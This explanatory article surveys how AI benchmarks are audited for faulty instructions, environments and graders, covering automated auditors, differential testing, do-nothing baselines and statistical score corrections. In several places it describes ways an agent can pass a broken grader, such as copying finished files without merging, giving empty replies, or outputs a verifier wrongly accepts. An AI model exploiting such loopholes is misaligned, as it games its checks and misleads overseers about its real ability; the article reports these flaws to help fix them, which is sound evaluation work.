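Wang and colleagues built Auto Benchmark Audit to work on almost any benchmark without adapting it first. One agent downloads the benchmark and indexes the files for each task. A second agent opens those files and looks for faults in the instruction, the environment and the evaluation. It must cite the file that supports each finding, explain the harm and suggest a fix. With Claude Opus 4.7, an audit costs about $0.60 per task. BenchGuard, which makes only one call, costs about $0.12 per task with Opus 4.6.

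The auditor rates severity by imagining that five competent developers receive only the prompt. If most would produce a solution that the tests accept, there is no fault, however hard the task is. The fault is minor if they could work out what the tests require, but only with deliberate effort. It is major if even an expert could not infer the missing information, or if the tests check something other than what the prompt describes. This takes less work than asking several real people to attempt the task, but it relies on the model to predict what they would do.

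The Terminal-Bench 2 task `install-windows-3.11` has a major fault. The prompt requires a virtual machine that programs can control through simulated keystrokes, which an engineer could set up in many ways. But the test connects only through a file at `/tmp/qemu-monitor.sock`, which the prompt never gives. In another benchmark, Toolathlon, the auditor found a script that was too lenient. The task is to find three researchers who fit a detailed profile, but the script checks for two very common names and doesn't check the third.

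Wang and colleagues ran static audits on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks:

| Domain | Tasks audited | At least one major finding | Minor findings only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and alignment | 3,900 | 42.2% | 15.7% |
| Medical | 4,014 | 41.5% | 13.3% |
| Professional work | 1,160 | 38.4% | 24.4% |
| Science | 3,233 | 25.7% | 16.8% |
| Multimodal | 8,330 | 24.7% | 13.3% |
| Agents and tool use | 3,337 | 20.6% | 20.3% |
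| Retrieval | 2,210 | 17.1% | 21.1% |
| Coding | 5,041 | 14.1% | 14.2% |
| Maths | 3,060 | 13.2% | 8.1% |
| All | 34,285 | 25.7% | 15.1% |

### Why the flagged share is not a fault rate

The 25.7% is the share of benchmark tasks that a model flagged, which does not mean that a quarter of all the tasks are broken. People reviewed only a small sample of 56 major findings and fully agreed with 73% of them, or 91% counting partial agreement. (An appendix gives the sample as 54, but 73% is possible only with 56.) The 95% confidence interval for full agreement runs from about 60% to 83%.

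Multiplying 25.7% by 73% gives about 19%, but that is not a fault rate either, because the reviewed findings came from only 12 prominent benchmarks. None of these were in safety or medicine, the two domains with the highest flagged shares, and nobody knows whether the auditor is equally precise in those domains.

The safety figure also depends heavily on seven of the 22 benchmarks, which account for about three-quarters of the flagged tasks. The auditor flagged 197 of the 200 tasks it read in BenchmarkCards and 115 of the 116 in PrefCleanBench, compared with 12 of 150 in DeceptionBench. When an auditor flags nearly every task in a benchmark, the cause is probably something all the tasks share. It could be one real fault in the grader or one misunderstanding by the auditor, and either would add a hundred or more flagged tasks to the total. A person could probably tell which by reading a few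 of the tasks.

Audits also miss faults, so the share of tasks they flag is not an upper limit on the share that are faulty. In SWE-bench Verified, the static audit found major faults in 21 tasks and only minor ones in another 36, while OpenAI's engineers had found material faults in 82. The totals are closer for SWE-Bench Pro, where the static audit flagged 227 of the 731 tasks, 85 of them for major faults, and OpenAI's two reviews judged 200 and 249 tasks broken. However, the audit and the reviews may not have flagged the same tasks.

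All these shares include faults in instructions and environments, so the share of tasks with a flagged grader must be lower still.

### What traces reveal

Wang and colleagues audited eight benchmarks both with and without traces. With traces, the share of tasks that the auditor rated as having a major fault was 8.5 percentage points higher, and the share with only minor faults was 2.4 points lower. Some of the extra faults, such as an online resource that had changed since the benchmark's release, could not have shown up in the files. But static audits, done without traces, were better at finding ambiguous metadata and tests that had leaked into the materials.

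On average, the static audit also rated 53% of the trace audit's major issues as major. Wang and colleagues say this supports the robustness of static audits. It also means that a static audit misses or underrates almost half of the major issues that a trace audit finds.

An auditor who sees an agent fail in a trace may look for a way to excuse it. *Verifying the Verifiers* found that weaker models tended to produce plausible defences of the agent and attribute its failure to the task. The best set-up in that study, GPT-5.2 Codex with a sandbox for running code, agreed closely with people about the cause of failures (a kappa of 0.833).

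Wang and colleagues checked whether their trace audit flagged only tasks that agents had failed, and found that it also flagged a fair number that agents had passed. However, a failing verdict could still make the auditor more likely to flag a task. A stronger test would be to audit the same trace twice, once with the verdict reversed, and see whether the findings change.

### Several audits of Terminal-Bench 2

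Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, is the best test of Auto Benchmark Audit. The benchmark's maintainers proposed fixes to 22 tasks without having seen the audit. Wang and colleagues set aside four tasks where the fix affected only things like memory limits or the reference solution, and extracted 21 faults from the other 18. The trace audit, using Opus 4.6, identified 14 of them exactly, a recall of 66.7%. Counting partial matches raises recall to 81.0%.

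Their list of the faults makes it possible to calculate recall for each category:

| Category | Faults | Identified exactly | Identified partly | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 10 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Environment | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Evaluation | 7 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The audit found nearly all the instruction faults but fewer than half of the evaluation faults. The sample is small, so this difference could be due to chance. Still, the results are the most direct evidence in these studies of how well models detect grading faults, and the detection rate for those faults is lower than the overall figure suggests. One of the two evaluation faults the audit missed was a test that required agents to build a program with `make` and rejected valid builds made with `cmake`.

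The list also includes a test that downloads data from GitHub. Wang and colleagues note that the maintainers did not fix this test. Excluding it changes recall only slightly, to 13 out of 20 (65%). A larger uncertainty is whether the model had seen some of the fixes during training.

The audit also flagged 11 tasks that the maintainers had left unchanged. Wang and colleagues checked the 11 findings on the seven most serious of these tasks. They fully agreed with eight findings and partly agreed with one. The maintainers' list was therefore incomplete, so a finding that did not match it was not necessarily wrong.

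Gabor, in *Every Benchmark is Broken*, describes a simpler audit of the same benchmark. He gave Claude Opus 4.5 each task's instructions, files, reference solution and tests, and asked it to rate from 1 to 5 how well the tests covered the task. The benchmark's developers had already spent an average of three hours of human review on each task and had instructed an agent to try to cheat. Claude still rated 15 tasks at 3 or below. Gabor reviewed these and considered ten to be real faults and two to be false alarms, which gives a precision of 83%. He felt unqualified to judge the other three.

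Claude gave its lowest rating to `fix-git`, in which an agent has to recover lost changes to a website and merge them into the main version. The tests checked only the contents of the website's files, and the finished files were already in a folder the agent could read, so an agent could pass by copying them without merging anything. Auto Benchmark Audit missed this fault even though it used a newer model and had traces. The difference may come from the question each audit asked. Imagining whether competent developers would pass helps find tests that reject valid work, but it doesn't direct attention to tests that accept invalid work.

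In another task, `regex-log`, the reference solution broke the instructions by accepting some IP addresses with leading zeros, and no test covered that case. One false alarm was a complaint that a test required only 90% accuracy, although the instructions stated that threshold. Gabor, the only reviewer, was a research fellow at Fulcrum, which develops an auditing tool.

Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, later used automated checks and a model as a judge to find faults in 28 of the 89 tasks, and released the fixes as Terminal-Bench 2.1. Auto Benchmark Audit's static mode had flagged 24 tasks, only five of them for major faults. A longer 2026 paper with the same main title explains that the workflow needed a separate verification stage because auditing alone did not reliably catch tasks that had broken since release, for instance when a package or website changed. Maintainers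 also reviewed the proposed repairs, since a task can often be fixed in more than one way and some fixes change its difficulty.

### Models that check other models' audits

Many of these figures come from using one language model to look for faults and another to decide whether its findings match the known ones. Tu and colleagues used Gemini 3.0 Flash for the matching, although it was also one of the five auditors. They instructed it to choose "partial" over "unrelated" when in doubt. Wang and colleagues used the same model and prompt for matching when they compared their tool, Auto Benchmark Audit, with BenchGuard. On BixBench, with Opus 4.6 as the auditor for both, Auto Benchmark Audit found 15 of the 24 issues and BenchGuard found 13.

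The number of issues counted as found depends somewhat on which model does the matching. With Gemini 3.0 Flash, the five auditors together found 20 of the 24 BixBench issues (83.3% recall). With GPT-5.4 the count was 19, and with Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was 17 (70.8%). Tu and colleagues then checked by hand every exact match behind the 20 and found no mistakes. This supports the higher figure better than agreement between models would, though a check by people outside the team would be stronger evidence.

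An audit's success can be greatly overstated if any flag on a faulty task counts as a detection, even when the model gives the wrong reason. *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* collects faults that the makers of coding benchmarks acknowledged when they released new versions, and tests whether a model can find them in the originals. GPT-5.4, running in Codex, identified the correct cause of 35% to 60% of them. Counting any flag would have overstated detection by up to 54 percentage points. For example, an auditor that flags 90 of 100 faulty tasks but gives the right reason for only 36 has a recall of 90% if every flag counts and 36% if the reason must be correct. A maintainer who follows the other 54 reports will look for a fault in the wrong place.

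The same study found that access to the benchmark's test harness could make GPT-5.4 worse at auditing. When GPT-5.4 ran its own solution and the solution failed, it tended to blame its own code instead of the benchmark. Gemini tended to avoid this mistake. Weaker models in *Verifying the Verifiers* made the opposite mistake of excusing the agent, so no single correction would suit every auditor.

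Even if the matching is perfect, the auditor may miss a flaw because it shares assumptions with whoever wrote the task. For example, a model that treats adjusting for sex as standard practice in a gene-activity study may fail to flag a question that omits this requirement. Agents built on the same model will make the adjustment without being asked and pass, so their traces will show no problem either. Using several models helps only if their assumptions differ.

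People can check a model's audit in different ways, so that it doesn't rest on models' judgment alone. ScienceAgentBench's developers know what they meant each task to measure, so their confirmation is strong evidence that a finding is real. The BixBench experts and the Terminal-Bench maintainers produced their lists without seeing the audits, so those lists can help estimate recall. Reviewers who only check a model's findings, as Wang and colleagues' did, can estimate precision but cannot find what the model missed. They may also agree too readily, because each finding comes with a confident explanation and a list of evidence.

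Their review would have been more informative if the reviewers had also checked some unflagged tasks, without knowing which tasks were flagged. Suppose an audit flags 200 of 1,000 tasks and reviewers confirm faults in 146. If they also find faults in 5% of a sample of unflagged tasks, then about 40 of the 800 unflagged tasks are likely faulty, and the audit's recall is about 78%.

Human reviewers can also be wrong. In one Toolathlon task, the agent must provide sources on 20 AI models, giving official websites priority over official code repositories. According to the audit, the only link the script accepts for Stable Diffusion 1.5 is one person's unofficial copy of the code. The human reviewer rejected this finding, and Wang and colleagues do not say why. If the audit describes the script correctly, the fault looks real, and an agent that follows the instructions will fail. Publishing a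 reason with each human verdict would let others resolve such cases.

Running a grader can settle some disputes that reading it cannot. In *Veritas* (2026), one model reports a suspected fault and a second tries to refute it. The fault counts as confirmed only if someone can write a solution that makes the real grader give the wrong verdict. By this standard, 27 of 82 graders in the Agents' Last Exam benchmark were faulty. Running a solution shows how the grader scores it, but a person or model still has to decide whether the solution is correct. This is sometimes easy, as with one faulty grader for a task about differences in gene activity. It ignored wrongly listed genes when calculating precision, so a program could add any number of them without losing marks.

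## Testing the grader with outputs whose correct verdict is known

*Veritas* ran solutions through a grader to confirm faults that a model had already reported. A benchmark's author can also test a grader before anyone suspects a fault, by running it on outputs whose correct verdict is already known. If the grader gets one of them wrong, it has a fault, even if someone reading its code finds none.

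### Changes that keep the verdict and changes that reverse it

The procedure starts with an output that someone has verified is correct without using the grader. The author changes it in ways the specification permits, such as reordering items, and checks that each version still passes. Then the author makes changes that cause the output to fail the task and checks that the grader rejects each version. Making one change at a time shows which change caused a wrong verdict.

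Suppose a task asks for each weather station's total rainfall in 2025, saved as a CSV file in the `results` folder with the columns `station` and `total_mm`. The correct totals are 812.4 for Ash, 640.0 for Birch and 590.5 for Cedar. The grading script opens `results/totals.csv`, reads the `total_mm` column and compares it with the reference totals in one line of Python:

`all(abs(a - b) <= 0.02 * b for a, b in zip(output, reference))`

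This looks like a sensible check with a 2% tolerance. The task is invented, but the verdicts below are the ones this script would give:

| Change to the correct file | Expected verdict | Observed verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | Pass | Pass |
| Write 640.0 as 640 | Pass | Pass |
| Add up monthly subtotals, which changes the last digit of a total | Pass | Pass |
| List the stations in reverse order | Pass | **Fail** |
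| Name the file `rainfall.csv` | Pass | **Fail** |
| Change Ash's total to 700 | Fail | Fail |
| Swap the names Ash and Birch but leave the numbers | Fail | **Pass** |
| Leave one rainy day out of Ash's total, giving 809.3 | Fail | **Pass** |
| Delete Cedar's row | Fail | **Pass** |
| Delete every row except the column names | Fail | **Pass** |

The script gets six of the ten wrong. It fails the renamed file because it looks for a name the instruction never gave, and it passes the swapped names because it never reads them. The last two errors come from `zip`, which stops at the end of the shorter list, so the script doesn't detect missing rows. With no rows, there is nothing to compare, and Python's `all` returns True for an empty list.

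The author could repair the script by making it accept any single CSV file in the folder, match totals by station name, require all three stations and apply a smaller tolerance of 0.1 mm. Running the ten files again would show whether the repair worked and whether it broke anything else.

Choosing the changes also tests the specification. Rounding 812.4 to 812 belongs on neither list until the author decides whether the instruction allows it. If the author can't decide, the instruction should state the required precision.

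For an agent that changes a database, one useful way to break a correct output is to keep the correct booking and add a cancellation that nobody requested. A script that checks only for the booking will pass this output. The method also works for testing judges, but a judge should grade each version several times because its verdicts can vary. If the judge compares pairs, it should grade each pair in both orders.

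### Reference solutions and independent ones

The easiest test is to grade the reference solution. If it fails, the environment, the grader or the reference itself is broken. A pass is only weak evidence that the grader works. The rainfall script, for example, passed its reference solution but gave the wrong verdict on most of the other files.

A reference solution that passes at release can fail later. OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, originally relied on live websites for part of its grading. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, by Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues, found that changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in OSWorld's Chrome section. One script looked for a page element called `search-date` that the site had removed, so it marked correct actions as wrong. Rerunning reference solutions every month or so would catch these failures.

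Independently written solutions can reveal much more than edits to the reference solution, which stay close to its author's approach. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) gives examples of approaches that the OSWorld team had missed. In one task, the agent must join two CSV files, but the instructions don't specify what to do with the second header row. Another task requires double spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, and an agent can reasonably either change the blank line between them or leave it alone. The team had spent over 400 hours on four rounds of checks before releasing OSWorld, yet outside groups later reported about 300 problems.

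The people who write these solutions should not have seen the reference or the grader. Programs from several different AI models are a cheaper substitute, but someone still has to verify them independently before using them to test the grader. Otherwise, a rejection could come from an error in the program or in the grader.

### The agent that does nothing

An empty answer should fail almost every task, and so should an agent that stops without taking any action. If either passes, the author needs to find out why. A grader that passes an empty answer is faulty even if no agent ever deliberately exploits it.

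The best-known result of this kind comes from the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu and colleagues developed from a study of 17 widely used benchmarks. It has 43 items in three parts. The part on task validity covers whether success requires the ability being tested, with items such as clearing data left by earlier tasks and keeping the answers away from the agent. The part on outcome validity covers whether the grader recognises success. For example, a script that searches for text should handle negation, or it may accept "not refunded" when the answer is "refunded". The third part covers what a benchmark's authors disclose about its limitations.

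Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting.

One of the ten was τ-bench, the original version of Sierra's customer-service benchmark. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The correct result is an unchanged database, so an agent that returns an empty response passes all these tasks. It scores 38%, while an agent built on GPT-4o scores 35%. An agent that replies with the whole database and changes nothing would score 40%, because it would pass one more task that only requires certain text to appear in the reply.

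The paper first presents the do-nothing result as a failure of task validity, then lists it under two checks for outcome validity. The second classification seems better because the grader checks only part of the task. It correctly requires the database to stay the same, but a customer-service agent also has to tell the customer that it can't make the change, and an empty response doesn't do that.

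Zhu and colleagues also describe the result as a 38% overestimate of performance. This is misleading for real agents, because one that looks up the ticket, reads the policy and refuses deserves its pass. An agent with no ability at all can score 38%, so that figure should appear next to every other score on the benchmark. The comparison also doesn't show that the GPT-4o agent was useless. It may have completed many tasks that required action and lost points by making changes it should have refused. Reporting the two kinds of task separately would show whether this happened. In τ-bench's retail section, only 6% of tasks have this problem.

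OSWorld has a similar floor. According to Epoch AI, about 8% of its 361 tasks are impossible by design, and an agent is supposed to say so. An agent that immediately declares every task impossible would therefore pass about 29 of them.

### The checklist's other estimates

Zhu and colleagues estimate that grading faults raise scores on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, by 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points. Some grading scripts pass any reply that contains the right text, no matter how much irrelevant material surrounds it. When the correct answer is "N/A", a judge accepts an empty reply. The team's blog post, *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, describes an agent that had to calculate the duration of a route and passed with the answer "45 + 8 minutes", although the correct answer was 63 minutes.

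For OSWorld, by contrast, the paper reports that broken website checks lowered the score of UI-TARS, an open-source agent, by 28 points in the Chrome section. That equals the share of Chrome tasks that were broken (13 of 46), so UI-TARS would have had to complete all 13 and be marked as failing each one. This seems unlikely for an agent that scored only about 40% on the repaired benchmark, so it is safer to treat the figure as an upper limit. On the whole benchmark, these 13 tasks could change a score by less than four points.

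The checklist's most practical result comes from CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security flaws in web applications. One type of attack makes a database pause by running a `SLEEP` command, and the original script detected it by searching the database's log for that word. A query that contained the word but never ran the command passed when it should have failed. This raised scores by 32.5 points. In trial runs, agents also succeeded at another attack suspiciously often, which led the team to a shortcut in the environment. Closing it lowered success rates by 10 points.

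Benchmark authors have started to apply the checklist to their own work. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), for example, goes through all three parts and reports that it has no human baseline. This disclosure is useful, but authors who check their own benchmark may overlook the assumptions that caused a fault.

### Which benchmarks have been repaired

Zhu and colleagues fixed both faults in CVE-Bench. The other three benchmarks have each had at least one major repair.

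For τ-bench, *SABER* (2025) rechecked the airline and retail tasks and released a corrected version, τ-Bench Verified. Some retail tasks had required the agent to pay "with the credit card" when the customer had several. Sierra drew on this work for τ³-bench. A copy of the project's description, *tau2 bench*, lists more than 75 fixes, including corrections to wrong expected actions, ambiguous instructions and impossible constraints. The description doesn't mention the problem of do-nothing agents passing tasks, so anyone using the new version should first test it with a do-nothing agent.

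*WebArena Verified* audited all 812 WebArena tasks, replaced the text searches with stricter comparisons and added checks of the websites' underlying data. On one agent, it reduced false rejections by about 11%. It also addresses the empty reply by requiring agents to return a status code, such as one for "not found", instead of the catch-all "N/A", according to ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* documentation. But when *Web$hell* (2026) used the new version, 23 tasks could not run because a required copy of Wikipedia was no longer available to download.

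Other teams have repaired WebArena in their own ways. *Surfer 2* (2025) corrected 71 tasks and replaced text matching with several judges, while *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) fixed the handling of punctuation, number formats and time zones. Each repair may be an improvement, but scores from agents graded with different repairs are not directly comparable.

XLANG Lab makes the same complaint about private modifications to OSWorld. About ten people worked for two months on its repaired version, OSWorld-Verified, which it released in July 2025. They changed graders more often than instructions, for example to ignore currency signs in spreadsheet cells or accept several correct versions of a file. Epoch AI reports that another 10% of the instructions have changed since then, so even two scores on OSWorld-Verified may not be comparable. XLANG Lab released a successor, OSWorld 2.0, in June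 2026.

### Running two programs on the same input

Differential testing runs two programs on the same input and compares the results. If the results differ, at least one program may be wrong. Nobody has to work out the correct result in advance. In a coding benchmark, one program usually contains the reference solution and the other contains an AI system's patch.

A test needs inputs for which correct and incorrect code give different results. The function ReLU, for example, turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged, so a test that uses only negative numbers can't distinguish a correct version from one that always returns 0. KernelBench had a subtler form of this problem, because it varied the numbers in its test arrays but not the arrays' shapes or their layout in memory. Daniel Kang (2025), who co-wrote the checklist, said in a talk that 31% of the kernels generated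 by the company Sakana AI that passed KernelBench were wrong.

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applied differential testing to SWE-bench. The researchers gave GPT-4o the issue, the original tests and an outline of the project's code, and had it identify the files, functions and lines where new tests belonged, then write them. They ran the new tests on the reference patch and on AI patches that had passed the original tests. Two of the researchers reviewed every case where the results differed.

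One issue asked for a curve-fitting function in the plotting library seaborn to handle missing data. In the original test, x and y were missing values at the same data points. An IBM agent's patch passed, but it dropped missing values from x and y separately and stopped with an error if the resulting lists had different lengths. A new test with a value missing only from x exposed the mistake.

The team also found a fault in the software that reads test results. When the log entry for a test ran over two lines, the software could mistake a comment for the test's name and lose track of the result. They corrected this and regraded the patches on two subsets of the benchmark:

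| | SWE-bench Lite | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with inadequate tests | 23 of 300 | 26 of 500 |
| AI patches that had passed those tasks | 599 | 584 |
| Of these, wrong according to the new tests | 170 | 92 |
| Wrong after correcting the log reader | 64 | 79 |
| Total wrong, without double counting | 176 | 169 |
| Leaderboard entries that changed rank | 18 of 44 | 11 of 45 |

The new tests rejected 28% of the passing patches for Lite and 16% for Verified. These rates apply only to tasks that the team already knew had inadequate tests, so they are much higher than the rate for the whole benchmark. In Verified, 77 of the 169 wrong patches were caught only by the corrected log reader, so nearly half the corrections needed no new tests.

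Most changes in rank were small. At the top of the Verified leaderboard, Amazon's agent fell from 55.0% to 53.6% and devlo's from 54.2% to 53.6%, leaving them tied. No agent on the Lite leaderboard moved more than three places.

### Tests aimed at the difference between two patches

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, studied 877 passing patches that three coding agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue, so a patch can break another part of the project and still pass. The researchers first ran the projects' other existing tests as well and found that 68 of the patches (7.8%) were wrong.

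They then built a tool called PatchDiff. It gives GPT-4o-mini the AI patch, the reference patch, and code that calls the functions the patches change, and prompts it to write a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. The tool runs each test 20 times with each patch to remove tests whose results vary by chance. It found a difference in behaviour for 260 patches, or 29.6%.

In one case, the maths library SymPy wrongly reported imaginary coordinates when a user created an ordinary point with automatic evaluation turned off. The AI patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates in that mode. This removed the false error and passed the tests, but it also allowed points that did have imaginary coordinates. PatchDiff's test created such a point, and only the reference patch rejected it.

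A difference from the reference doesn't prove that a patch is wrong. Wang, Pradel and Liu reviewed 77 of the 260 patches by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. They couldn't decide about the other 51 because the issue didn't specify the behaviour on which the patch and the reference differed. One of the 51 fixed a crash when saving a figure but left the figure's `canvas` attribute empty after reloading, while the reference kept it available.

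From these results, they estimate that 11.0% of passing patches are wrong, which would inflate the agents' scores by an average of 6.4 points (6.2 in the abstract). If all 51 undecided patches were wrong too, the share would be about 31%. The lower estimate is more reasonable, because rejecting a patch for behaviour the specification leaves open would be a false rejection.

For the same reason, removing every patch that PatchDiff flags is a poor way to correct scores. It would shrink the gap between two of the agents, LearnByInteract and OpenHands, from 7.2 points to 2.2, but most of the removed patches might be acceptable. Neither this correction nor the one based on the projects' own tests changed the order of the three agents.

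Both studies graded the same set of OpenHands patches, so their results are directly comparable. UTBoost's corrections lowered the agent's score by six patches, from 53.0% to 51.8%. The developers' existing tests alone found 19 wrong patches and lowered the score to 49.2%. UTBoost therefore missed many wrong patches, and a patch that passes one round of extra testing may still be wrong.

### Disagreement between graders

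The same idea works with any two graders. If the specification determines whether an output is correct and the graders disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. Reviewing disagreements, as in the Omni-MATH study, finds errors much faster than reviewing outputs at random.

The number of disagreements depends on how many errors the graders share:

disagreements = errors by A + errors by B − 2 × errors they share

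Suppose graders A and B each grade 1,000 outputs, and A gets 60 wrong while B gets 40 wrong. If their errors are independent, they will share about two. They then disagree on about 96 outputs, and a reviewer who checks these will find 58 of A's 60 errors. If they share 30 errors, they disagree on 40 outputs, and the reviewer will find half of A's errors. Agreement rises from about 90% to 96%, although neither grader is more accurate.

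Disagreements between two graders show the minimum number of errors, but not the maximum. If they disagree on 40 outputs, one of them must be wrong at least 20 times, but both could also be wrong on any number of the outputs where they agree.

Two graders are likely to make the same errors when they have something in common. The original SWE-bench tests, UTBoost and PatchDiff all rely on the reference patch. If the developers' fix contains a bug and an AI patch has the same one, no comparison with the reference will reveal it. Two judges given the same incomplete reference answer can also make the same mistake.

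Reviewing only the runs that a grader failed misses false acceptances, so the corrections can only raise scores. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), for example, people reviewed every run that the grader had failed. They changed a verdict only when the evidence showed that the agent had met the requirements, and they gave the state of the website more weight than the agent's own account. The manual review of CORE-Bench has the same limitation.

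Having reviewers check a random sample of the outputs on which both graders agree, both passes and fails, gives some protection against errors the graders share. If reviewers check 60 and find no errors, the true error rate among the agreed verdicts is probably below 5%. Outputs with known verdicts also help, because those verdicts come from the specification and not from either grader. If two rainfall scripts both used `zip`, both would pass the file with no rows, and the table of expected verdicts would show that both were wrong.

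## What grading errors do to scores, and how scores are corrected

Outputs with known verdicts can show how often a grader errs as well as whether it errs. With that information, one can estimate how far a benchmark's score is from the true success rate. Let p be the share of a system's outputs that satisfy the specification, r the share of those that the grader wrongly rejects, and a the share of the other outputs that it wrongly accepts. Then:

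observed pass rate = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a

If p is 0.60, r is 0.10 and a is 0.05, the grader passes 54% of all outputs correctly and 2% wrongly, so the score is 56%.

The two errors cancel when pr = (1 − p)a, which in this example happens at a true rate of one third. The grader therefore scores systems below that rate too high and systems above it too low. It also shrinks the gaps between systems by 15%, because the observed rate rises by 1 − r − a, or 0.85 points, for each point of real improvement. Two systems that truly solve 60% and 70% would score 56% and 64.5%.

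### Recovering the true rate

Solving the equation for p gives the correction:

p = (observed pass rate − a) / (1 − r − a)

Here it gives (0.56 − 0.05) / 0.85, which is 0.60. Epidemiologists have long used this formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model judges and deals with a complication, which is that nobody knows r and a exactly. They come from a labelled sample, and their uncertainty carries over to the corrected score:

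variance of p ≈ [Var(observed rate) + p² × Var(r) + (1 − p)² × Var(a)] / (1 − r − a)²

Suppose the grader scores 1,000 outputs and passes 560. People then label another 200 outputs from the same system, drawn at random, and find 120 correct and 80 wrong. The grader rejects 12 of the correct ones and accepts 4 of the wrong ones. These are the possible estimates:

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
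|---|---|---|
| Grader alone, no correction | 56% | 52.9% to 59.1% |
| Human labels alone | 60% | 53.2% to 66.8% |
| Formula, with r and a from the 200 labels | 60% | 54.3% to 65.7% |
| Formula, if r and a were known exactly | 60% | 56.4% to 63.6% |

The uncorrected interval is the narrowest, but it misses the true rate of 60%. Grading more outputs would only narrow it further around the wrong number. With the formula, even an unlimited number of graded outputs would leave an interval of ±4.4 points, because the error rates would still be estimated from 200 labels.

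The calculation treats outputs as independent. Ten attempts at one task often succeed or fail for the same reason, so 200 labels spread over 20 tasks provide less information than 200 labels on separate tasks.

### When the formula breaks down

The formula divides by 1 − r − a, so it becomes unstable as r + a approaches 1, the point at which the grader passes good and bad outputs equally often. The scripts that Moussa and colleagues generated in one step rejected everything, so r was 1 and a was 0. This makes the denominator zero, and every system scores 0% whatever its true rate.

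A grader can pass bad outputs more often than good ones. When Moussa and colleagues removed the planning step from their method, the resulting scripts passed 3.4% of the programs that the human-written scripts accepted and 13.7% of the programs that the human-written scripts rejected. With such a grader, a better system would tend to score lower. The correction formula can reverse this in principle, but it divides by the difference between the two rates, about −0.10, so an error of one point in the observed rate would change the estimate by about ten points.

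Their final scripts had a false-rejection rate (r) of 34% and a false-acceptance rate (a) of 9%. If a new system scored 5% with them, the formula would give a true rate of −7%, because scripts with that false-acceptance rate would pass about 9% of outputs even if all of them were wrong. A small negative result can be chance, but a clearly negative one means that the measured error rates don't apply to the new system, and setting the result to zero would hide this.

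### Prediction-powered inference

Another method avoids the division. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference in 2023 as a general way to combine many cheap predictions with a few reliable measurements. For a pass rate, it takes the grader's score on all the outputs and adds the average difference between people and the grader on the labelled sample:

estimate = grader's pass rate on all outputs + (human pass rate − grader's pass rate on the labelled sample)

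In the example, people passed 120 of the 200 labelled outputs and the grader passed 112, a difference of four percentage points. Adding this to 56% gives 60%, with an interval from 55.0% to 65.0%. This interval is a little narrower than the formula's and clearly narrower than the one from human labels alone.

The method also works better with a bad grader. If a grader fails everything, both of its pass rates are zero and the estimate is just the human pass rate. A grader that gives random verdicts would add noise and make the interval wider than it would be with human labels alone, so later versions of the method give the grader less weight when it agrees poorly with people.

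Either method can fail if the labelled sample is unrepresentative. Researchers often have people label the disputed or surprising outputs. This is a good way to find faults, but the raw error rate in such a sample is far higher than the rate across the whole benchmark. If researchers know how many outputs are in each group (the disputed or surprising ones and the rest), they can still use the labels by weighting each group's error rate by the group's size.

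### Error rates that differ between systems

A correction that uses the same r and a for every system only stretches the scale of the scores, so it can't change the systems' order.

Suppose system A truly solves 70% of tasks and system B solves 66%. The grader wrongly accepts 5% of bad outputs from both, but it rejects 16% of A's correct outputs and only 10% of B's because A writes its answers in less familiar forms. A then scores 60.3% and B scores 61.1%. Correcting both scores with B's error rates gives 65.1% for A and 66.0% for B, so B still leads. Putting A ahead requires correcting each score with that system's own error rates, or making a separate prediction-powered estimate for each system.

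This seems to happen often, since rule-based maths verifiers, Omni-Judge and GPT-5 as a judge all erred more on some models' outputs than on others. A benchmark that ranks 20 systems therefore needs labels for each of them, or at least for the few whose order matters. Error rates also go out of date, because a model trained against a verifier can learn to produce outputs the verifier wrongly accepts, such as the answers consisting of a single brace.

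METR used a simple version of the formula in its study of maintainers. It divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, which is the correction with r set to 0.32 and a set to 0. This is right only if maintainers never accept an unfit patch and reject good patches from AI systems as often as they reject good patches from people.

### When the human labels are uncertain

Both methods correct a score towards what the human labellers would have given, which may differ from the true score. Suppose 60% of outputs are correct, and people randomly mislabel 5% of the correct outputs and 5% of the incorrect ones. They will pass 59%, and both methods will correct the score towards 59% even if a perfect grader had already reported 60%. Having several people label each output reduces random errors, but it doesn't remove mistakes they all make.

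People sometimes disagree about what the specification means, and a majority vote hides this disagreement without resolving it. If people agree on 184 of 200 outputs, passing 112 and failing 72, but cannot settle the other 16, the pass rate is anywhere from 56% to 64% before allowing for sampling error. Reporting both figures would be more honest than picking one reading of the specification.

### Why faults show up when systems improve

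Suppose 8 of 100 tasks have graders that reject everything, and the other 92 have perfect graders. If a system is as likely to solve the faulty tasks as any others, its results on average will be:

| True success rate | Score | Real failures | Successes recorded as failures | Share of recorded failures that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18.4% | 80 | 1.6 | 2% |
| 50% | 46.0% | 50 | 4.0 | 7% |
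| 80% | 73.6% | 20 | 6.4 | 24% |
| 95% | 87.4% | 5 | 7.6 | 60% |

The graders are the same in every row. Someone reviewing the weakest system's failures would have to read about 50 to find one that was graded wrongly, and could reasonably conclude that the benchmark was sound. With the strongest system, most of the recorded failures are grading errors. This fits what CORE-Bench's team found: many grading errors came to light only once an agent could solve most of the tasks.

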